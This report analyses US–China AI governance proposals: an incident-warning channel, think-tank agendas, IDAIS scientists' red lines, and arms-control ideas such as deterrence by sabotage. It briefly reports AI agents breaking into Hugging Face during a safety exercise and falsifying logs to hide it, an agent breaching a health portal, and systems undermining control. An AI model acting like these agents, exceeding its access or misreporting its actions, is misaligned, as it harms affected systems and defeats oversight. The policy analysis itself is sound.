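Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As of late November, the summit had not yet taken place.

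### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escapes from a test at an American company and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. Beijing could mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington, detailed enough to be believable, might prevent retaliation.

This is plausible. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. VOA reported both cases and asked several specialists how a US–China channel might work. The Australian case shows a limit of any bilateral channel, since a warning system between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia.

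Washington must know about an accident before it can warn Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. These exist only in part. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but it normally allows fifteen days, which is much too slow for a crisis. Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a federal review, but it is voluntary and covers models before their release. China has more to build on, since its internet regulator already requires security assessments from developers of large language models and its cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents.

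The two governments must also agree on which incidents to report, and specialists' suggestions differ. Triolo would expect a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. A break-in that caused no damage would meet only Triolo's threshold. Neither government has published a threshold. The American criteria for deciding which models need review cannot help set one, because the government is keeping them secret to avoid revealing what it knows about cyber operations. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is public and grades risks, and Asia Society suggests it as a reference for technical talks.

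The line needs people who can answer it and understand the messages. Triolo thinks this would require dedicated technical staff, possibly in existing safety institutes. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which knows more about testing advanced models than any other part of the government. Its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions and does not test models itself, though some of its members do. The September announcement did not specify who would staff either end. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the staff would also need a way to contact them.

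Secrecy may be the hardest problem. To be useful, a warning must include what the model did and how it got in, but those details also reveal the model's abilities to a rival, and perhaps flaws in widely used software. A vague warning reveals less but is harder to believe, especially when the recipient suspects a deliberate attack. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, but no published rules cover this.

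Each country therefore has some of the pieces, but the parts that the two governments would have to agree on do not exist, at least in public. The channel could still start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks, which Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA was the most realistic short-term goal.

### Three agendas for the dialogue

American researchers published several plans for the dialogue before the September summit. They disagree mainly about whether either country should change its behaviour in return for a change by the other.

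MacCarthy and Schonander say it should not. They want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and share their methods for assessing and reducing a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could bring down critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests models before release and keeps them under control. The talks would exclude export controls on chips, Chinese access to American models and China's policy of releasing models openly. They rule out a treaty "or even shared norms" as a goal, but allow that red lines might enter the dialogue after trust has grown. They regard the Lima affirmation as a good precedent because each country had its own reasons for the restraint and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

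In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. The talks would help each do this more competently and show it how seriously the other took the problem. Without that information, leaders tend to assume that their rival is ignoring safety to win, which gives them a reason to do the same. Sheehan does not expect American officials to trust Chinese assurances, but he thinks that in a long technical conversation they can tell whether the other side has really worked on a risk.

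Sheehan would reject an offer from China to adopt safety measures in exchange for looser chip controls. He argues that making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government that does it as a grudging concession will do it badly. This argument is good for research but weaker for a measure such as delaying a release, where even a reluctant government could comply and the other side could see whether it had. A larger problem is that parallel action depends on each country finding safety worth the trade-offs without any promise from the other. Sheehan admits that the approach might not be enough and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

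The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the view that safety research needs time, which competition takes away. It urged the American delegation to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and then ask outright whether China was open to slowing AI development when a real danger required it. The idea of "pacing" came from a letter by employees of AI companies, who had not specified how it would work. The think tank did not specify this either, but proposed five results for September:

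- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control of AI

The summit produced something close to the first and a weak version of the third, because the SI Dialogue had a date but no mandate to discuss pacing. The published accounts show no sign of the others.

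The Center for American Progress report proposes publishing safety research because better control techniques give no country a lasting competitive advantage, so both countries lose by hiding them. Sheehan is more cautious, because learning to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. He would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, but he wants officials to watch that balance closely. His view implies case-by-case decisions instead of a general promise to publish everything.

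### Who could carry out an agreement?

All three plans need officials who understand advanced models and can commit their governments. Asia Society argues that neither country has such officials in one place, and calls this the "expertise-authority gap". It warns that without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow through, the presidents' support produces a channel rather than a process.

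CAISI is an example of the American side of the problem. Its testing agreements with the leading companies are all voluntary, and it cannot stop a release. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to pause publishing its test results. The Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024, but only for nuclear risks. The National Security Agency has far more power, but an intelligence service is an awkward choice for early talks with China. The national cyber director had sought to lead on advanced models, but KJZZ reports that Trump had replaced him by November.

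In China, the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the security services all claim authority over AI, but none specialises in the risks of the most advanced models. The foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot give the others orders. Asia Society expected any workable arrangement to take at least one to two years and to combine technical channels with political oversight. It thought biological and nuclear misuse might be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants such abilities to spread, whereas cyber operations are a source of tension between them.

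The choice of negotiators so far supports this diagnosis. Bessent and He are both close to their presidents, but they are economic officials, and the Treasury has little AI experience and few AI staff. Having them lead also makes it hard to keep chips out of the talks, as the Brookings and Carnegie plans both require. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was responsible for both the dialogue and the measure Beijing was protesting against.

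### Brakes and human control

Trump set limits on the dialogue as soon as the September summit ended. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. He estimated the lead at a year or more and said, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." Bessent had given a different reason on 8 September, saying that America could not pause because China would not.

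Xi spoke more cautiously about the technology. During the visit he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. But he did not offer to slow down either. Before the summit, Trump had claimed that Beijing shared his wish to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

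A post by the Chinese state broadcaster in early September was more demanding, and many observers took it as Beijing's conditions for the talks. The broadcaster asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition" and to show that any rules would bind American companies equally. It also suggested joint testing and possible regulation of abilities that could cause serious harm. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race. Some people on each side thus saw safety talks as the other side's way of catching up.

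By 20 November Trump had moved, at least in words, from rejecting brakes on AI to announcing joint guardrails. That day he also said that "whoever wins SI wins" and that he wanted only older chips to go to China. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, who concluded that Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That would fit a concert, but neither president has said what his side would give up for one.

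### Notification, restraint and denial

The answers to the four questions are the same for most of the official steps. The governments exchange views or warnings, and each then decides for itself what to do.

| Text or clause | What it governs | Who decides | Enforcement | Third states | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Protocol" on non-state actors (May) | Others' access to powerful models | Not specified | Not specified | Would receive the resulting practices | Points towards condominium |
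| SI Dialogue (September) | Exchange of views | Each state alone | None | Not mentioned | No co-management |
| Incident channel (September) | Warnings | Each state alone | None | Not mentioned | No co-management |
| Humans in major military operations (November) | Each state's own forces | Each state alone | None | Not mentioned | Parallel restraint |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Not specified | "The two of us", with no rule | Not specified | Not mentioned | Not specified |
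| MacCarthy and Schonander | Each state's own safety practice | Each state alone | None | Might join later | No co-management |
| Sheehan | Each state's own safety practice | Each state alone | None | No stated role | Parallel restraint |
| Center for American Progress, pacing talks | Speed of development in both countries | Consultation | Not specified | Washington would consult allies first | Prospective concert |

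The SI Dialogue's stated task is only to exchange views, so it isn't a concert, which would require the two governments to accommodate each other. The pacing talks come closer to a concert because each country would eventually slow its own work on the understanding that the other would too. The "AI red phone" in the same plan would only carry notifications, so it belongs with the incident channel.

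Bessent's protocol is different because it concerns what others are allowed to have. Even so, the two governments could carry it out in a modest way, with each requiring its own companies to guard their models against theft and telling the other government how this is done. That would be parallel restraint, and few countries would object to keeping such tools from criminals and terrorists.

China's model releases make this modest version insufficient. Almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and modify them. A developer cannot keep an open model from a criminal group while leaving it available to a university in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya. To deny powerful models to non-state actors, the two governments would have to agree on which models nobody could download, and that decision would bind every third state that relied on those models. The arrangement would be a condominium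 in the political sense if each government could block the other's choice. MacCarthy and Schonander avoid this outcome by keeping Chinese open models out of the negotiations, but they do so to protect the talks, since Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold China back.

Bessent also told CNBC in May that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and "then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Other countries would receive rules they had not helped write. But a condominium requires two equal partners, and Bessent seems to have meant American rules that China would accept. He said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. Beijing's demand that rules bind both countries' companies equally is incompatible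 with that idea, so the condominium label has to stay provisional until the two governments publish a decision rule.

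## What do joint statements from unofficial US–China dialogues ask for?

Scientists and former officials from the United States and China were discussing the dangers of advanced AI before their governments first met in Geneva, and they have asked for far more than the governments have agreed to. Their meetings are Track II dialogues, in which experts or former officials talk without representing their governments. Talks between governments are called Track I.

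Two of these dialogues have lasted for years. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from several countries, who publish joint statements with requests to all states. The other dialogue, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, deals with national security, and each side publishes its own papers. The IDAIS scientists have proposed a global body that could enforce its rules with penalties, whereas the Tsinghua researchers mostly propose more consultation.

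### Ditchley and Beijing

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Bengio, of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the announcement by Russell's research centre, CHAI, lists nineteen signatories, only four of whom worked at Chinese institutions.

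Most of the requests in the joint statements concerned what each government should do at home. The statements asked governments to make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and submit to independent audits. They also asked governments to monitor large data centres, track accidents and define "red lines". If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The statements asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

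The only decision rule in the Ditchley statement was domestic, and it would require developers to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross the red lines. The Chinese version is firmer because developers must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval, which amounts to a licence. Internationally, the signatories asked only for an "international coordination process" and for cooperation in keeping the ability to shut systems down. They assigned the governments of leading AI nations a special responsibility but proposed no special powers for them.

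Participants drew up the red lines at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' record of the first four meetings, lists 24 signatories for Beijing, just over half of them from China. They included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, but nobody from a leading American AI company.

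IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five of these lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
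- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The scientists again wanted each country to register its most advanced models, but they also wanted national regulators to adopt "globally aligned requirements". They wrote, "Access to global markets should be conditioned on domestic regulations meeting these global standards". An international audit would decide whether a country's regulations met the standards. Because the test applies to a country's laws instead of a company's conduct, even a careful developer could lose its foreign customers if its country had lax laws.

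Red lines on what AI systems can do are hard to maintain because systems tend to gain abilities as AI improves generally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 either came close to the red line on cyberattacks or crossed it, but nobody can be sure which because the signatories did not define "serious financial losses".

### Venice

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about enforcing the red lines. The organisers list 31 signatories, including more people from outside the US and China than might be expected. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed, as did the head of Singapore's AI safety institute and a senior manager at a Singaporean government agency. A researcher at Anthropic also signed.

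IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) goes into more detail about institutions than any other statement in the series. The signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities, and described a system that states would build in stages.

Each state would first set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI accidents on its own territory. These authorities would then agree with one another on emergency preparedness. They would commit to registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents and setting tripwires, warning signs chosen in advance that trigger a response. They would also draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing promised in 2026 covers a small part of this. It involves only those two governments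 and includes none of these commitments.

An international body would bring the authorities together. According to the signatories, it "would ensure states adopt and implement a minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures". The body would gain the powers to do this over time. It could eventually set standards and use verification to enforce what the signatories called a Safety Assurance Framework. States could back this up with incentives and penalties, "such as conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards".

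Under the framework, each country would use its own authority to impose duties on developers. Models below an "early-warning threshold" would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check its claims, and a state could require outside experts to approve the case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut a model down if someone used it outside the conditions its safety case assumed.

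Last, the signatories asked for international funds to pay for research on safety and verification. Many governments and philanthropists would contribute, so that no single state controlled the work. In the longer term, the signatories wanted a regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe, but they did not describe the regime.

### Is the market-access clause a directorate?

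The clause on market access could belong to either an open treaty or a directorate. Any state may join an open treaty on equal terms. In a directorate, a few states with large markets direct the body, and the others comply because they need to keep selling in those markets.

The wording favours an open treaty. The Venice signatories asked the same of every state, reserved no seats and gave nobody a veto. American and Chinese developers would face the same standards as all others, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. States would enforce the rules "mutually", so in principle Kenya could close its market to an American model, just as the United States could close its market to a Kenyan one.

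Trade penalties can also exist in a treaty among equals. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is open to all states and forbids its members to import those chemicals from countries that neither join nor comply. Originally, members could tighten the limits only with a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of their consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest consumers extra weight. In 1990 they agreed to replace the consumption test with a requirement for majorities among both developing and developed countries. This gave poorer members more power without changing the trade penalty. The classification of the Venice body likewise depends on its voting rule, which the signatories did not specify. It would be a directorate if states voted according to the size of their AI industries, and closer to an open treaty if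 they voted as equals.

Even with equal votes, states with larger markets would have more leverage. An Emirati company that lost its American, Chinese and European customers might have to give up on advanced models, while an American company would lose little if it were shut out of the Emirates. Only states with a safety authority could take part, and most had none in 2024. The signatories wanted all states to create one, but a poor country would still have to find staff for it.

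IDAIS's Beijing statement relied on an international audit to judge each country, but its Venice statement mentions no such judge for market access, which adds to the problem. If each state decides for itself whether another has complied, a state with a large market is free to punish others by denying them access. The signatories may have meant the new body to make this judgement, but they did not say that a state must wait for its finding.

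The penalty would also be weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The leading American companies do not offer their models in China, so Beijing has little access to withdraw. People could also keep downloading China's open models even if their developers were barred from selling abroad. So the penalty would fall mainly on third states. As written, the clause is closer to an open treaty, but without a voting rule and an independent judge it could easily produce a directorate.

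### Shanghai and London

When IDAIS met in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing systems had shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Earlier IDAIS statements had treated loss of control mainly as a future risk. The 32 signatories included an Anthropic researcher, an adviser to the American company xAI, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun and two staff members of a Chinese government research academy.

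Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, lists three requests: that developers give assurances of safety, that states commit to red lines others can verify, and that funders invest in systems that are safe by design. The red lines now concern what AI systems do rather than what they are able to do, so a breach is easier to recognise but may be recognised too late. IDAIS's summary adds that an international body would coordinate standards and verification, but mentions no voting rule or penalty.

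The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four original conveners among the signatories. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, published the statement in English and in its official Chinese translation in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement deals mainly with criminals and terrorists, who the signatories expected to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year.

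Many of the London requests are technical. Governments should protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, learn to test models for dangerous abilities, and require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Developers should give defenders early access to powerful models, check users' identities, and filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for open models.

The London signatories also asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger tests and, where necessary, a delay in release. They wanted these levels "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", which could mean a treaty, or a separate law or contract in each country. The proposal would also give companies a part in setting the rules, which they did not have in the Venice plan. The signatories thought delays especially important for open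 models, because nobody can recall them after release. Leading Chinese scientists accepted this even though many Chinese companies release their models openly.

The London meeting is the only one of the five whose requests name the United States and China. The signatories gave "leading AI jurisdictions" a "particular responsibility for coordination", meaning these two above all but also others with significant abilities to develop, deploy or test AI. They did not repeat the Venice requests for a new international body and a market penalty. The English and Chinese versions differ slightly on how closely states should cooperate. In the English version, states should "commit to prevention efforts", which each could do alone, while in the Chinese version they should commit to making those efforts together.

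### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and the Tsinghua centre held fourteen rounds of talks between October 2019 and June 2026 but have not produced a joint list of demands like those of IDAIS. Each side has released its own research reports, along with three reports on terminology. The terminology reports are useful groundwork because words such as "safety" and "control" do not translate neatly.

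The Tsinghua side's most recent collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), was published just after Trump and Xi agreed to an official dialogue. Xiao, Sun and colleagues write in it as individual scholars. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, worries that a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack. She asks for more expert talks, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety tests, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations.

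In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, wants the two countries to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and to promote it together at the UN. They could later extend it to other strategic weapons, though experts would have to work out which. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Instead, he proposes that the two sides identify the risks at each stage of deploying a weapon and deciding to use it, and look for red lines that both could accept. His proposal would move beyond the Lima affirmation towards a concert.

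Sun denies that such cooperation is "intended to construct any form of a 'G2' model", in which the two powers would jointly manage world affairs. The denial alone proves little, since Bull expected great powers to avoid stating their special position openly, but Sun's requests are consistent with the denial. Other nuclear powers would be free to refuse, and he wants ways of grading AI risks that a wider range of countries can accept. He comes closer to claiming special status when he says that no effective system can work without both China and the United States. That is probably true, though, and he doesn't use it to claim a veto for them.

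The two dialogues also follow different theories of how rivals come to agree. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide 2023), a guide for organisers, recommends inviting people from third countries so that the talks look less like a contest between two powers. It also suggests avoiding military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. IDAIS has mostly worked this way, and Heide now runs the organisation behind it. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is limited to the two countries and takes up the nuclear and military questions that a scientists' meeting avoids. Perhaps for that reason, its participants ask the governments for less.

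### Applying the test

The four questions produce no condominium, because none of the requests would let Washington and Beijing jointly decide for everyone else.

| Text or clause | What it governs | Who decides | Enforcement | Third states | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley: registration, audits and shutdown | Developers in each country | Each state's regulator | National law | Same duties as the pair | Parallel restraint |
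| Beijing: market access | Each state's AI laws | An international audit; who sets the standards is not specified | Loss of market access | Same duties as the pair | Open treaty |
| Venice: emergency agreements | Each state's preparations for accidents | The national authorities, with no voting rule | Not specified at first | Can take part if they have an authority | Open treaty |
| Venice: market access | Each state's compliance with global standards | Not specified | Mutual penalties | Same duties, less power to punish | Open treaty that could become a directorate |
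| Shanghai: verifiable red lines | The behaviour of AI systems | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| London: delayed release | Models with dangerous cyber abilities | Governments and developers, with no voting rule | A "legal compact" | Not specified | Not specified |
| London: coordination on threats | Warnings and other information | Leading AI jurisdictions, with no voting rule | None | Less responsibility for coordination | Points towards a directorate |
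| Sun: human control and red lines | Strategic weapons | Consultation | None | Free to adopt the same principle | Prospective concert |

An open treaty fits none of the three models. Its members make decisions together, so it goes beyond parallel restraint, but it gives the great powers no privileges. The London statement's "leading AI jurisdictions" are the kind of inner group a directorate needs, but the signatories have not proposed a wider body for them to lead.

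### Do the two governments share these concerns?

The scientists' requests are more likely to succeed if officials in both countries already worry about the same things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 44 documents collected in April 2024: laws, policies, company white papers and papers announcing new models. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people.

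Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages. They labelled each relevant passage by the risk it described, the governance approach it proposed, or both, using categories adapted from an archive at Georgetown University. Two authors then separately graded the two countries' agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved differences in their grades by discussion.

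They found at least moderate agreement on every major risk they tracked except privacy. Agreement was strong, for example, on the risk that users know too little about a system and its outputs, which an American risk-management framework and a Chinese safety standard treat similarly. Other promising topics were the reliability of AI systems, the need to consult widely and the use of AI to improve safety.

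These topics are more ordinary than machines that copy themselves, and the two countries could discuss them without creating a world body. They could also agree about a risk without wanting to manage it jointly. For example, both governments may want reliable AI but pursue it separately, which would be parallel restraint.

The sample contains about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the only American companies it covers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers did not calculate how often their coders agreed. Much of the American evidence comes from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and expect some continuity, but the study is better evidence of how the US government saw AI in early 2024 than of how it sees AI now. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and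 signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, so the study is not independent of the dialogues it would help to justify.

### Signatures that bind nobody

Signing a Track II statement does not commit any government. Bengio and Yao cannot register a model or close a market, and a former vice-minister cannot make promises for her successors. This makes it easier to agree. The Venice signatories could endorse trade penalties because none of them would have to impose one on a powerful country or explain the cost to voters.

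Most claims that the statements had influence come from people involved in the dialogues. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by FAR.AI, which then housed the Safe AI Forum, reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines after the Beijing meeting. In FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang says that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as references for their policies and regulations, but he gives no example.

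The evidence of access to officials is firmer. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the statement, met a vice-minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo. But Concordia AI points out that the official accounts do not specify which safety risks they discussed.

Ideas from the statements have appeared in Chinese policy and research, although this doesn't prove that the statements were the source. An action plan released at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025 called for mutually recognised safety tests, much as the Venice signatories had. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication and deception, and tested eighteen large models against them. Its researchers had signed the Venice statement, so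 the laboratory and the dialogue may have influenced each other. In 2026 Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research institute MIRI. Many others were giving the same warning by then.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) claim in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks helped prepare the official meeting in Geneva. That is plausible because the two institutions had been discussing AI and security for more than four years by then. But they offer no details, and they too have written for Brookings. If the Brookings–Tsinghua talks did help, they did not keep the official talks from lapsing.

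Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs, as Soviet scientists did at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. These ties may limit what the Chinese participants can say, but they make their signatures better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate, whereas an American professor's signature is almost no evidence of Washington's position. The organisers' accounts describe meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai but name no serving American official at any of the five dialogues. Incident reporting is the only measure in the statements that Washington has clearly taken up. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the United States proposed the notification system in September 2026. The Hugging Face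 attack two months earlier is a likelier reason for the proposal than the scientists' statements.

Even if it doesn't influence policy, a joint statement can correct the belief that the other side is ignoring safety. Guest and colleagues note that a published account can show that experts in both countries are worried. Sheehan hopes official technical talks will provide much the same reassurance. A statement by scientists is weaker evidence than an official test result, but Chinese and American scientists have kept producing such statements even while their governments were barely talking.

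## What do the arms-control-style proposals ask the two powers to do?

The scientists behind the IDAIS statements wanted every state to follow the same safety rules. Other authors start from nuclear arms control, because Washington and Moscow limited some of their weapons while they remained enemies. Four proposals of this kind are an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, a strategy of deterrence by sabotage, a draft treaty against superintelligence, and the calls in 2026 to "pace" AI development. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability, not the US government's official term. The proposals range from a private conversation between the two presidents to a council with power over every large group of AI chips in its member states.

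### A summit first and an agency later

The earliest of the four proposals is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Kissinger, who negotiated with the Soviet Union as national security adviser and secretary of state. They asked Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to talk at length, face to face, around that November's Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each president would explain his own view of the risks of AI, what his government was doing about the catastrophic ones, and how it kept its companies from exporting such risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise them, along the lines of a Track II dialogue. Later, countries with advanced AI programmes would negotiate an international framework and create an agency like the IAEA.

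The two presidents did meet that month, at Woodside, and their officials held the Geneva talks six months later.

Despite its title, the article proposes no limit on any AI system. Kissinger and Allison dismissed three stronger proposals: Elon Musk's six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and Gary Marcus's global governing body. Each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. They claimed that no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use against it.

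The history Kissinger and Allison recount supports a narrower claim, that the superpowers gave up weapons they feared only after both had learned to build them and each could count the other's. The superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 and eliminated a whole class of missiles in 1987 under those conditions. Kissinger and Allison doubt that anyone could count AI in the same way, since it is digital and its deployment is hard to observe.

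They proposed starting with the United States and China because, they argued, only those two could train the most sophisticated models. In the Cold War, too, the two leading powers had a common interest in keeping a dangerous technology from everyone else. The article uses the word "condominium" for a plan by Henry Stimson, Truman's secretary of war, to share the American atomic monopoly with Stalin and Churchill so that the three could stop the bomb from spreading. This is the political sense of the word, with three partners instead of two. By the time the plan reached the UN in 1946, it had become a proposal for an international authority that alone would possess atomic weapons, and the Soviet representative rejected it.

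*AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a Strategist commentary from the week of the San Francisco summit, raises a difficulty for the proposal. Washington's October 2022 chip export controls were containment in the Cold War sense, meant to keep a key technology from a rival. Containing the dangers of AI is a different task that needs China's help, and Beijing might well ask why it should help while it was the target of the controls. Kissinger and Allison mention that China lagged in making advanced chips, but they don't discuss the controls, so they don't answer this question.

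Kissinger and Allison concede that AI is moving too fast for the lengthy negotiations that produced nuclear treaties, so they want restraint to begin at home, with mandatory safeguards such as testing models for extreme risks before release. The first stage of their plan therefore combines parallel restraint with talks, and it would become a concert if the talks led either side to make concessions. The agency they propose for a later stage points towards a directorate, because the countries with advanced AI would negotiate its rules before other countries joined. Kissinger and Allison don't specify how the agency would vote or on what terms latecomers would join.

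### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers can restrain each other without a signed agreement. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

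Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers already deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence alone. A state that did so might lose control of the system, which would endanger every state, or keep control and be able to dominate the rest. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and each state holds back because it knows this.

A rival could disrupt an AI project in several ways. It could begin by spying, then use insiders to tamper with the training data or subtly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. Defence would be hard. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the project's cost into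 the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

None of this involves a joint decision. The limit is whatever a rival will tolerate, and the rival can change it without notice and carries out the punishment itself. A project is at risk if any one state finds it unacceptable, so a third state with good hackers could in principle enforce its own limit. A concert requires accommodation. Two states that deter each other adjust to each other, which can look like a concert, but a deterred state may concede nothing and wait for a better chance.

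The nuclear case shows the difference between deterrence and co-management. Mutual assured destruction resulted from the two arsenals and would have held even if the United States and the Soviet Union had never spoken. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was co-management because the two governments agreed to leave themselves open to attack so that neither would be tempted to strike first.

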